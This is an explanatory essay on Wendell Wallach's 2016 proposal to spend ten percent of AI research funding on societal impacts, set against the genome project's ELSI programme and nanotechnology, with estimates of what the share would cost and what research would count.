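# Wendell Wallach's proposal to spend ten percent of AI research funding on societal impacts

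## What did Wallach propose, and why?

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, was a lecturer at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics in 2016, where he chaired a study group on technology and ethics. He had written *Moral Machines*, with Colin Allen, about making robots sensitive to right and wrong, and *A Dangerous Master* (2015), about how societies can govern new technologies. In February 2016, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Washington, he recommended that ten percent of the funding for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics be spent on the effects of intelligent machines on society. A fixed share of a research budget reserved for one purpose is called a set-aside. Researchers could still spend the other ninety percent as before, and the proposal would not make anything illegal.

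In the abstract of his AAAS talk, *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, Wallach proposed that "10% of funding for research in AI/robotics" go toward "studying, managing, and adapting to the societal impact of intelligent machines." The abstract does not specify a budget, eligible projects or an agency to direct the funding.

The three verbs cover different work. Studying is ordinary research, such as measuring a machine's effect on wages or the law. Managing is closer to governance and includes standards, codes and the people who write them. Adapting concerns the people who have to live with the results. Defense One, a news site on military affairs, covered the talk in an article that also ran in The Fiscal Times as *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots*. The reporter's version includes a fourth verb, "shaping", and in it the money is for more than keeping robots from being deadly.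 Researchers are also meant to work out how the system they are designing could put people out of work, and how to help those people adapt.

That gloss leaves unclear whether the ten percent would come from each project or from the field as a whole, and whether safety research would count toward it. The reporter wrote of "your research project money", which suggests that every team would spend a tenth of its own grant on studying consequences. Wallach's wording fits better with a share of the whole field's funding, which a funder could provide by paying economists and lawyers without changing the engineers' grants. The reporter also counted robot safety as part of the ten percent, but the abstract, though otherwise largely about AI safety, mentions only "societal impact" for that share.

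The part about jobs is somewhat at odds with Wallach's other remarks. In Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), the talk that launched the book, he cited an estimate that computers could take over 47 percent of American jobs, and he warned of a "distribution crisis". But he looked for remedies more in political economy than in technology. In a September 2016 interview, Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he recalled the president of a company whose robots move boxes from racks to trucks, who was worried about the tens of millions of people who do that work. Wallach doubted that this was really the president's problem because, in his view, societies will adopt machines that raise productivity and must then find another way to provide for people who lose their wages. If he is right, it isn't clear why the AI research budget should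 pay for adaptation. Probably the best answer is that it would pay only for finding out what adaptation requires, since income support for millions of workers would far exceed any research budget.

### The committee and the presidential order

Wallach made two other recommendations alongside the ten percent. One was a governance coordinating committee for AI and robotics, which he had developed with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Wallach and Marchant (2013) had argued in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* that regulation by government agencies would not be enough for such technologies, and that somebody had to coordinate the other measures. The AI committee would favour soft governance: industry standards, professional codes, insurance terms and other ways to guide conduct without legislation. Wallach told Defense One that its members might come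 from government, the military, business and the public.

In *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the two men explained how the committee would work. Its staff would collect information about the existing rules and voluntary programmes for a technology, look for gaps and overlaps, and bring the interested parties together to address them. They would try soft measures first, and turn to legislation only if those proved impossible or insufficient. The committee would have no regulatory power of its own, but it would have some leverage because it could warn an industry that it would otherwise propose legislation, which was likely to be more bureaucratic than self-regulation.

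Research money would help such a committee, whose staff would struggle to find gaps in oversight without studies by scientists and social scientists. Marchant and Wallach expected the committee to advise federal agencies and foundations on what research was needed, and a ten percent share would give those funders money to act on its advice. The share might also cover the committee's own costs, since "managing" is a broad word and Wallach had left open in the launch talk who would pay for the committee. He doesn't draw these connections in the AAAS abstract, where the recommendations are just bullet points, but they are easy to infer from the 2015 article.

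The other recommendation was a presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision, violate existing international humanitarian law. Because the order would rely on existing law, nobody would have to draft a new rule. Wallach doubted that a conventional arms-control treaty would work, since the difference between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one might be a line of code. He wanted the United States to treat machines that make life-and-death decisions as *malum in se*, a Roman legal term for something evil in itself. This recommendation has little to do with research budgets, and it is the only one of the three that amounts to a prohibition.

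### Where the figure comes from

Wallach had been drawing up policy lists for years before one included the ten percent. Wallach (2011) set out a nine-part approach to emerging technologies, which ranged from challenging the assumptions that drive innovation too fast to engaging the public and setting up flexible oversight, but did not include a funding share. In the launch talk of June 2015, he noted that the National Academies had recommended funding research on ethical, legal and societal impacts alongside the technologies, and that the US nanotechnology programme had spent 0.3 percent of its budget this way. He named no target of his own in the talk. Eight months later he asked for ten percent, more than thirty times the nanotechnology programme's share.

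The 2016 sources agree except for a small discrepancy over dates. Shelton (2016) reports in a Yale interview, *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, that Wallach gave both his presentation and a press briefing on February 13, and made the three recommendations at the briefing. The AAAS conference programme, *Emergence of Intelligent Machines* (2016), lists the symposium on Sunday, February 14, and Defense One also reported that he spoke on a Sunday. The briefing most likely took place the day before the talk.

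The earliest documented statements of the ten percent figure are the abstract and the briefing, and it is unclear whether the figure came from *A Dangerous Master*. Wallach wrote in the abstract that his recent publications described "some" of the recommendations more fully, but he did not specify which. He could have meant the committee and the presidential order, which both have an earlier history. Two reviewers of the book, Adam Thierer in Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016) and Eleonore Pauwels in Issues in Science and Technology's *Surviving the Techstorm*, discussed the committees but mentioned no funding share. The new preface to the 2024 reissue (Wallach, 2024) does not include one either. The abstract, the launch talk and the preface also do not mention the Human Genome Project, whose ethics programme is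 the obvious precedent for a set-aside.

This is only weak evidence about the chapters themselves, since reviewers leave things out and a preface doesn't cover everything in a book. But it gives no reason to credit either edition with the ten percent figure or a comparison to the genome project, so it is safer to attribute them to the 2016 meeting.

### The reasons, and what they support

Most of Wallach's case has to be drawn from his earlier writing and talks about emerging technologies in general. In the launch talk he predicted that social disruptions, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would increase dramatically over the next 20 years. He said he hoped people would act and prove him wrong.

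Wallach's reasoning starts from the pacing problem, the gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws and oversight meant to guide it. He accepts that the gap has always existed, but thinks it is growing because innovation is speeding up. In the launch talk he called himself a "friendly skeptic" about machines reaching human-level intelligence, but argued that the gap was widening whether or not progress was exponential. Marchant and Wallach added that government regulation seemed to be getting slower.

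Research can narrow the gap if it helps regulators or standards bodies prepare for what is coming. But research takes time, and a study that begins when a product appears may finish after the product is already widely used. The pacing problem supports the form of Wallach's proposal rather well. Because he proposed a percentage, spending on societal impacts would double if spending on AI research doubled, and nobody would have to go back to a legislature for more. A fixed sum would fall behind as AI research grew, which is the kind of lag Wallach complains about.

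In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that it is very hard to change. On this view, funding research on societal impacts looks rather futile, because the findings come either too early to be reliable or too late to be useful.

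Wallach rejects the choice as too simple. He argues that between the two ends, every technology passes through inflection points, periods when people can still change its course and know enough to try. A small change during one of these periods can lead to a very different outcome. These windows "open and close very quickly", he told Shelton in the interview, so somebody has to watch for them. He gave two examples in the launch talk. When health authorities feared that bird flu and swine flu might mutate into a pandemic strain, they built up communication and infrastructure to catch an outbreak early. And in 2013, when people believed that patents already covered 44 percent of human genes, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent them.

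These examples show that decisions at the right moment can matter, but they are weaker evidence that research can identify that moment. The Supreme Court had to rule because a case reached it, not because a programme of social research had found an opportunity. Inflection points are also much easier to spot afterwards. Still, if such periods exist, people who already understand a technology's effects are better placed to use them than people who only then begin studying it. This is probably Wallach's best argument for funding the work early. He applied the same logic to superintelligence, which he considered distant and doubtful. In the September 2016 interview, he praised engineers for starting on the problem of control anyway, because by the time anyone knows whether such machines can be built, it may be too late to ask whether they can be managed.

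Wallach also worries about complex systems, such as financial markets and power plants, which have many interacting parts and can fail in unexpected ways. He listed five causes: incompetence or wrongdoing, design flaws, neglect of low-probability risks, "black swans" (high-impact events that nobody foresaw), and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which something goes wrong although nobody has done anything wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, three components failed at the same time. Engineers had planned for each failure separately but had not considered that combination, and doing so would have meant considering countless others.

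This only partly supports the proposal. Research can help with design flaws and with risks that people underestimate. But if there are too many possible combinations to count, no amount of study will produce a complete list of what might go wrong, even with a larger budget for forecasting. The example is a better argument for adapting, the last of Wallach's verbs, which would mean building systems that recover and institutions that can respond to failures they did not predict. Resilience engineering is among the fields he wanted AI researchers to draw on.

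In the abstract that contains the recommendation, Wallach also argued that making AI safe takes more than new algorithms. It needs people from machine ethics, risk analysis, testing and verification, robot law and several other fields, who tend to work in "silos". They know little of one another's results, miss chances to collaborate and often repeat one another's work. Wallach had recently received a grant from Elon Musk for workshops with the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that would bring some of these people together.

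This is the least convincing of the four as an argument for more funding. Duplicated work is a sign of poor coordination, and giving the same silos more money would produce more duplication. By Marchant and Wallach's own account, nanotechnology in the 2000s had federal agencies, university centres, a think-tank project, an international council and over a dozen significant voluntary schemes, but lacked coordination among them. Workshops and a committee would address this for much less than a tenth of a research budget. However, Wallach told Shelton that the few scholars pressing for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until recently, so there may have been too little work to coordinate.

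There are decent reasons to spend more on societal impacts, to start early, and to tie the amount to AI spending, but they would support three percent or twenty as well as they support ten. To justify a particular figure, Wallach would have needed an estimate of what the necessary work costs, evidence about the point at which an extra dollar spent on consequences stops being more useful than one spent on the technology, or a precedent with known results. He offered none of these with the recommendation. Ten percent therefore shouldn't be treated as a finding, though he doesn't deserve much blame for this, since a round number in a press briefing is mostly a way of saying "far more than now".

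### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* defends letting people try new technologies without first asking permission, reviewed Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* in April 2016, shortly before the two were due to discuss it in Washington. He called it by far the most thoughtful of the recent books critical of technology. He criticized the book rather than the ten percent proposal, but much of his criticism applies to any plan to manage technology in advance.

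Thierer's first complaint was that Wallach asks hundreds of smart questions but answers few of them. Wallach has no test for when a technology calls for hard law and when softer measures will do, though Thierer admitted that his own side had done no better at saying exactly when precaution is justified. They disagree more deeply about how people learn. Thierer believes that many problems "can only be worked out through ongoing trial and error", with remedies such as product liability to deal with harm after the fact. In his view, planners cannot reliably tell in advance which innovations to slow down, and slowing the wrong one would lose its benefits.

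This is a serious argument against a ban or a licensing scheme, but a much weaker one against a funding share, because a share doesn't require anyone to slow down or ask permission. If the total budget stays the same, engineers have ten percent less to work with, and some useful technical research won't happen. But that loss is limited, and funders can reverse it in the next budget.

Trial and error also needs someone to notice the errors. Some are obvious, like a crashed car, but others, such as a slow fall in wages across an occupation, show up only if somebody has collected the data. Thierer himself wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits before they act, and someone has to estimate them. A programme that measured the effects of machines already in use would serve his approach about as well as Wallach's. If the unanswered questions are good ones, as Thierer says, that is also a reason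 to fund work on them. Whether the money would produce answers or just more questions depends on what kind of research it funded.

Some of Thierer's objections still apply. He doubted that people could agree on what counts as harm, whose values should prevail, or what body could legitimately decide. Research can describe these disagreements without settling them. He also worried that established companies might capture a coordinating committee, or that a technology's loudest opponents might gain a veto through it. The same could happen to whoever distributes the ten percent. He suspected that critics who call for "a conversation" about a technology often want to stop it. An engineer might suspect a similar motive behind a research programme whose findings could later justify restrictions.

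The harder problem for Wallach is that nobody has to act on research findings. In both of his examples of an inflection point, the people who changed the outcome, health officials in one case and judges in the other, had the authority to act. Research funded with a tenth of the budget could have informed their decisions but not made them. That may be why he also asked for a committee and a presidential order.

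## What does the Human Genome Project's ethics programme show about reserving a share?

The closest precedent for Wallach's set-aside is the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The programme pays for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics, and people now also use the term ELSI for such research on other technologies. The programme has continued for more than twenty years since the project ended, so it has a long record to judge.

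James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, started the ethics programme in October 1988, soon after he took charge of the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) recounts that Watson set aside 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget on his own authority, while answering a reporter's question at a press conference. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, recalls that the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the scientists. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson replied that the public was already worried, the official asked why he would draw more attention to those worries.

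In *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (2024), Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues argue that the decision was less accidental than this story suggests. Biologists had argued through the 1970s about whether they could regulate their own work on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one species into another), and Watson had been closely involved. In 1988 the bioethicist Thomas Murray urged Congress, with Watson in the room, to encourage research on the ethical problems the project would raise. Anyone asking for that much public money would have had to offer something in return. This explains why Watson promised to pay for ethics, but not why he promised a share of the project's own budget, an idea that, according to Juengst, nobody had suggested before.

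The plan was to start at 3 percent of the NIH genome centre's grant money and rise to 5 percent within three years. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, added 3 percent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Congress wrote the NIH share into law in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which required the genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ELSI proposals. By the time the law passed, almost five years after one director committed the money, the programme already had staff and grantees.

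### How the share worked

The two agencies held the money and gave most of it out as research grants. NIH published a list of topics, and scholars outside the government proposed projects. Peer reviewers ranked the proposals, as they would for laboratory science, and NIH funded the best. A working group of outside experts, first chaired by the psychologist Nancy Wexler, advised both agencies and set up task forces on policy questions.

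NIH's 1990 list had nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions, the history of eugenics, patents, and philosophical questions such as what counts as a disease. The smaller Energy Department programme focused on privacy, the fair use of genetic information and public education, and ended when the project did.

The NIH centre became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997. It applies the 5 percent only to its extramural budget, which funds researchers outside the government. The amounts were small by the standards of genome science. The programme had $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. Juengst notes that by 1993 it had handed out a little over $10 million, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year alone. By the end of fiscal 1999, Dolan and colleagues report, NHGRI had spent more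 than $58 million on ELSI and the Energy Department $18.2 million. *Nanoethics*, a Bioethics Today blog post, puts NHGRI's total up to 2003 at $125 million. That would mean roughly $17 million a year after 1999, which is plausible because the programme received $18.9 million in 2016.

### What the money bought

The programme's work on cystic fibrosis is a good example of its success. After researchers found a gene linked to the disease in 1989, doctors had to decide whether to offer everyone a test for carrying it. Other NIH institutes did not fund studies of this question. In 1991 the ELSI programme called for proposals, funded seven studies, and brought the investigators together regularly to avoid duplicating work. Boyer and McEwen (2026), in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, connect these studies to a 1997 NIH conference on screening, and that conference to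 practice guidelines for obstetricians and geneticists. Wallach complained that AI safety researchers work in silos, a problem this funder dealt with by making its grantees meet.

The programme's clearest achievement is probably the creation of a research field. Before it began, according to Dolan and colleagues, there was virtually no literature to help people understand and address the social effects of a new technology. ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. In 2020 the programme spent about $4 million, 18 percent of its budget, on training new scholars.

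The programme's effect on the law is harder to measure. Supporters partly credit it for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers can use genetic information. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen say that early grants on discrimination laid a foundation for the act, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the concrete results of ELSI research. But neither account shows how the research changed anyone's vote, and the act came 18 years after the programme began. Both accounts also come from people with ties to the programme. Boyer and McEwen helped direct it, as Juengst had before them, and it paid part of the salaries of Dolan, Lee and Cho. It seems safe to say that the research contributed to the act, but these accounts don't establish that the act depended on it.

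Juengst documents a smaller case in more detail. The working group asked the federal agency that enforces employment law whether the new Americans with Disabilities Act would stop employers from screening applicants' genes. The agency first answered that the act covered only tests that diagnosed an existing condition. After about three years of argument with ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, it agreed that the act covered all genetic testing before employment.

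ELSI research also played a part in one of Wallach's examples, the 2013 Supreme Court ruling against gene patents. Dolan and colleagues report that ELSI findings had informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence. But the programme was slow to gain this influence. Although the 1993 act had mentioned patents by name, Boyer and McEwen say the programme had no team able to influence patent policy until after it began funding large research centres in 2004.

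### Paying your own critics

Critics objected from the start that a science agency was funding the people meant to scrutinise it. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, pointed out that their own list of research priorities did not rate the most important question, whether the project should go ahead at all. Watson said, possibly as a joke, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", according to Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group.

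Juengst accepts that the programme took the value of genome research for granted. He argues that its grantees were still free, because they chose their own projects, peers judged the proposals, and NIH had little say over what a scholar concluded. Some grantees did criticise the project, and one geneticist said the programme was the only one in federal science he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Dorothy Nelkin criticised the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and the historian Lily Kay challenged the concepts behind it.

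The events of 1996 cast doubt on this defence. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour. Andrews resigned that February and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy was limited because it was not a freestanding commission. He and an Energy Department official then commissioned an outside review, which recommended a new structure, and the remaining members resigned. The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in for Andrews, had meanwhile called it absurd to spend 95 percent on sequencing and 5 percent on its social consequences, and asked why the split should not be 50:50.

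The dispute damaged the advisory group more than the grants, which fits Juengst's view that a scholar with a peer-reviewed grant is better protected than an adviser inside the agency. But even if an agency doesn't interfere with scholars' conclusions, it can still decide which questions get money. Karabin and colleagues cite Andrews's recollection that in one funding round all but one of the projects concerned two genes that Collins's own research group was studying.

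### From findings to policy

A House committee reported in 1992 that the programme had no process for bringing policy recommendations to Congress, and it proposed a separate advisory commission. Juengst thought this misunderstood the programme's purpose. He called the programme an "un-commission", whose job was to build up knowledge and a community of people who could use it and would find their own ways to influence policy.

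His best evidence is a problem that nobody had put on the programme's list, and that a commission with a fixed agenda might well have missed. Scientists who hunt for disease genes often study large families, and at a 1991 conference researchers and patients asked how to recruit relatives, what to tell them, and whether to disguise published family trees. A second meeting found that research groups were reading the same federal rules in contradictory ways. By the end of 1993, the federal office that interprets those rules had added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it sends to every research ethics board in the country.

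Dolan and colleagues only partly agree with him. They think it would be a mistake to demand that ELSI research prove a direct effect on policy. But they want funders to specify who is responsible for taking the findings to policymakers, and they would rather have agencies outside NIH make national science policy. The 1996 review had similarly recommended a policy committee above NIH, at the level of the health department.

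Wallach's proposal would face the same gap between findings and policy. The genome programme's history is a fairly good argument for pairing a funding share with a coordinating committee, as he did, and for keeping the committee independent of the funder.

### A narrower set of questions

Karabin and colleagues are more concerned about what happened to the research after the working group ended. NIH increasingly placed ethicists and social scientists inside large scientific studies, a practice known as embedded ELSI. Karabin and colleagues trace it to a $30 million study from 2000 to 2006 that examined screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a genetic disorder that causes iron to build up in the body. NIH set in advance the ethical questions, the survey method and the periods when the ELSI researchers could work. The researchers asked people about their experience of screening but did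 not learn the views of those who might have refused it. They also could not ask whether the screening study should go ahead.

The embedded work still had an effect, according to the same article. Expert bodies decided against screening the general population, partly because the medical benefit was uncertain and partly because of concerns about cost, insurance and the psychological effects of the results.

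Boyer and McEwen are more positive about embedding. Their main example is the HapMap Project, which studied how DNA varies among human populations. ELSI researchers there insisted that the geneticists consult local communities before collecting samples. This slowed the project and frustrated some of the scientists, but it helped to protect HapMap from the accusations of exploitation that had plagued an earlier effort. Researchers inside a project can change how it is done, but they seem to give up most of their chance to ask whether anyone should be doing it. Karabin and colleagues want to keep embedding but give the researchers more freedom over what they study.

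Even outside these studies, the programme has mostly kept to medical topics. An advisory group found in 2000 that the programme had funded very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses, and suggested that NIH's standard grant format might be the reason. Boyer and McEwen still list it as an open question whether the programme should fund work on DNA testing in criminal investigations or immigration.

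### The programme in 2026

NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside at $23.53 million in fiscal 2023. The money looked less secure in 2025, because the Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIH by nearly 40 percent, as the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) protested. Congress did not adopt the cut. Hutter (2026), in *Director's Update*, gives NHGRI's budget for 2026 as $663.2 million and the administration's request for 2027 as $620 million.

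Five percent of the whole 2026 budget would be about $33 million, but the share applies only to outside grants, so the ELSI programme probably receives closer to the 2023 figure. In May 2026 the institute's advisory council received a plan, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), to continue the grants with minor changes of wording. NHGRI announced the coming call for proposals in a June 2026 forecast but did not specify an amount. A share written into law has survived several changes of director and a proposal for deep cuts, which is an advantage over a promise made at a press conference.

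### Nanotechnology: 0.3 percent or $42.6 million?

Wallach himself compared his proposal with the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's programme for research on matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He said that 0.3 percent of its budget had gone to ELSI research. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, estimated that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had committed about $10 million to research on the social implications of nanotechnology over the initiative's first four years, while all federal agencies together had spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology. That is just under 0.4 percent, close to Wallach's figure. The yearly federal figures in Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, add up to a similar total of $2.85 billion for 2001 to 2004.

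Bioethics Today gives a far larger number, $42.6 million in a single year, which the blogger saw on a slide during a talk. That would be 4.4 percent of the $960 million in federal nanotechnology funding in 2004, close to the genome programme's share. The post says much of the money was apparently for "education", but gives no amount.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. Bennett and Sarewitz counted one agency's spending on social research. The $42.6 million covers the whole federal government and includes education, which may not involve research on consequences. The larger figure also seems to come from a slightly later period, when spending was rising. After a nanotechnology act became law in December 2003, NSF planned a centre for nanotechnology and society at about $2.6 million a year, which by itself would have doubled the earlier average. Wallach's 0.3 percent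 is believable for research in the early years, but too low for everything agencies filed under ethics and society.

The percentage depends as much on the total it is measured against as on what gets counted as spending on societal impacts. The same $10 million is 1.3 percent of the $750 million that NSF itself spent on nanotechnology in those years. An official could meet part of a ten percent target by reclassifying a teaching budget.

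The history of nanotechnology does support the idea that money can create a field. Bennett and Sarewitz found that scholars of science and society had almost entirely ignored the subject until federal grants appeared around 2001. They also report that the congressional staff who drafted the 2003 act thought the genome programme had made a major mistake in separating ELSI research from laboratory work. The act directed nanotechnology centres to combine the two as far as possible, much as NIH was doing with its embedded studies.

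### How far the comparison holds

Watson could reserve a share because he controlled a budget. Two agencies paid for the American side of the genome project, and Congress could bind the larger one by statute. Nobody has similar control over AI research funding. Universities, foundations and many government agencies provide some of it, but companies provide most, and their spending does not pass through Congress. A public agency that funds AI research could copy the genome programme almost unchanged. To reach company-funded research, a government would have to tax companies, regulate them or persuade them to reserve a share themselves, and the genome project provides no evidence of how well any of these would work.

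The independence of the research would also be harder to protect. NIH had no product to sell and a long tradition of peer review, yet it still clashed with its own advisers. A company that paid for studies of its own machines would have a commercial interest in the results, and it would have to build the safeguards that Juengst already had.

Wallach's proposal also covers a much broader subject, the effects of intelligent machines on society as a whole. Genetics raised problems for a fairly short list of institutions, such as clinics, insurers and employers, and the cystic fibrosis researchers knew which professional bodies would write the guidelines. The broader scope of Wallach's proposal may justify a larger share of funding, but it also makes it less likely that somebody will be ready to use any given study.

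Wallach's ten percent is double the minimum that Congress set for the genome project's ethics programme. It is also nearly three times the ethics programme's share of NHGRI's whole budget, which is about 3.5 percent if its 2023 funding is compared with NHGRI's 2026 total. Other countries' programmes are no closer to Wallach's figure. Dolan and colleagues list Dutch genomics programmes that reserved 4 and then 5 percent, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes that reserve between 2 and 5 percent.

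None of this means ten percent is too much, and Duster would have called it too little. But the genome programme can't show what a second five percent would achieve. It also started with less than $2 million and grew as more people learned to do the work. An AI programme that started at ten percent would probably struggle at first to find enough good proposals.

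## How much money would ten percent be, and what would count?

Wallach didn't say whose spending the ten percent should apply to, so at recent spending levels it could mean about $420 million or more than $6 billion a year.

### US federal research

The narrowest plausible base is US government spending. The White House put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, the year before Wallach's talk. Ten percent of that is about $110 million. The genome project's starting share of 3 percent would have been about $33 million, and its later share of 5 percent about $55 million.

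The latest figures come from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) separates core AI research from AI work inside other programmes, such as medical data analysis. For 2025 it estimates $2,357 million for core research and $1,834 million for the other AI work. Ten percent of the $4,191 million total is $419 million. The National Science Foundation accounts for $890 million of the total, so if that agency alone adopted the rule, it would spend $89 million on societal impacts, nearly four times the genome institute's ELSI set-aside in 2023.

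The administration requested $2,823 million for 2026, which would have cut the ten percent to $282 million. Actual spending is probably higher than the request, because more than a third of the proposed reduction was at NIH, where Congress rejected the deep cuts.

Even this base depends on what is counted. Ten percent of core AI funding alone would be $236 million in 2025. Wallach also asked for a share of robotics funding, and adding the robotics research that NITRD doesn't already count as AI raises the sum to $457 million. Part of the growth since 2015 also comes from a change in counting, since NITRD created its separate AI category only for the 2020 budget. For 2023, Federal Budget IQ (2023) counted close to $1.9 billion by adding the core category and the national AI institutes, while NITRD's broader count was $3.1 billion.

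### All public research

A worldwide total would have to combine budgets that governments define differently. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that in 2021 US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI and the European Union $1.2 billion. Ten percent of the two together is $270 million.

The totals for other years are partly guesswork. If the EU spent 80 percent as much as the United States in 2015, as it did in 2021, together they spent about $2 billion. If EU spending has not fallen since 2021, together they spent at least $5.4 billion in 2025. The public total is higher in every year, because these sums leave out China and all other governments.

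### Public and corporate research together

Companies pay for most AI research. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science, surveys them every year. In 2023 they spent $62.4 billion of their own money on AI research and development that they carried out in the United States, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Adding that year's $3.1 billion of federal spending gives $65.5 billion, and ten percent of that is $6.55 billion. Companies did another $2.4 billion of AI work that others paid for, but some of that money was probably federal, so including it could count the same dollars twice.

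These figures are official but not very firm. NCSES warns that more than half of each AI estimate comes from adjustments for missing answers. The growth also looks suspiciously fast. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* put all business AI R&D at $20.6 billion in 2020, and NCSES reported $37.0 billion for 2022. The comparable total for 2023 is $64.8 billion. That one-year rise of $27.8 billion equals 92 percent of the growth in all business R&D. Companies may have moved money into AI that quickly, but some probably just started describing existing software projects as AI.

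The corporate figure for 2015 has to be a guess. The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) puts total US business R&D in 2015 at $355.8 billion. AI made up 3.8 percent of business R&D in 2020. If its share in 2015 was half that, companies spent about $6.8 billion on AI R&D, and the public and corporate total was about $8 billion.

| Base | 2015 | 3% | 5% | 10% | Latest | 10% of latest |
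|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | $1.1bn | $33m | $55m | $110m | $4.19bn (2025) | $419m |
| US federal and EU | about $2bn (guess) | $60m | $100m | $200m | $5.4bn (2025, guess) | $540m |
| US federal and companies | about $8bn (guess) | $240m | $400m | $800m | $65.5bn (2023) | $6.55bn |

The last row is probably out of date. If the combined total has grown by 24 percent a year since 2023, it passed $100 billion in 2025.

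It may also be too broad, because Wallach wrote "research" and most corporate R&D is development, the work of making or improving products. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts development at 79 percent of the 2023 total. If AI spending split the same way, about $13 billion of the companies' $62.4 billion was research, and ten percent of that is $1.3 billion. But research and development are harder to separate in AI than elsewhere. As Brookings points out, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, as basic research in 2017, and companies almost immediately built it into their models.

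Total AI investment is the wrong base for Wallach's proposal because it covers much more than research. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) report in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* that the AI industry worldwide invested over $340 billion in 2021. Ten percent of that would be $34 billion, about eight times the entire federal AI research budget for 2025. US companies reported only $37.0 billion of AI R&D in 2022.

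The combined base is closest to Wallach's wording, since he refers to funding for the whole field. But only the federal base could be used in practice, because a single government controls it and publishes the accounts.

### What would count

Wallach proposed funding work on studying, managing and adapting to the societal impacts of AI. YaleNews (2016) left out "managing" when it reported the recommendation, which would narrow the range of eligible work. Under either version, a reasonable test is that research on how machines affect people and institutions would count, while research on making a machine work better would not.

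Labour economics would clearly count, for example a study of how warehouse robots affect wages. So would legal scholarship, for example on who should pay when an autonomous car injures someone. Public consultation counts as managing societal impacts if officials use the answers to make a decision, but meetings that an agency holds only to make a technology more popular are publicity.

Only some fairness and bias research should count toward the ten percent. Brookings cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial bias. That study should count because it examines how existing systems affect people. Developing a new method for balancing a training dataset is closer to ordinary engineering, even if the motive is the same.

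Technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable, mostly fails the test because it studies the machines themselves. It may still prevent more harm than anything else on the list. But if controlling a machine counted as managing its impact, almost any improvement in reliability would qualify, and the ten percent would no longer protect funding for the economists and lawyers who have no other claim on an AI budget.

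Retraining is the hardest case because it is clearly a way of adapting to AI but isn't research. At an assumed cost of $10,000 a person, the whole $419 million would retrain only about 42,000 people, while the company president Wallach met was worried about tens of millions. The ten percent should cover trials of which courses get people back into work, but not the courses themselves. It should also exclude training for AI specialists, which NSF includes under education and workforce development in its account of its AI spending.

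### Meeting the target on paper

Loose definitions would let an agency meet the ten percent target without changing its research. For example, a hypothetical agency spends $100 million a year on AI: $90 million on algorithms and robots, $5 million on testing whether its systems are reliable, $3 million on teaching students to program them, $1 million on asking users which screen layout they prefer, and $1 million on a study of wages. Only the wage study is clearly about societal impact, so the true share is 1 percent. But the agency could report 10 percent by counting the testing as "managing", the teaching as "adapting" and the layout survey as "studying".

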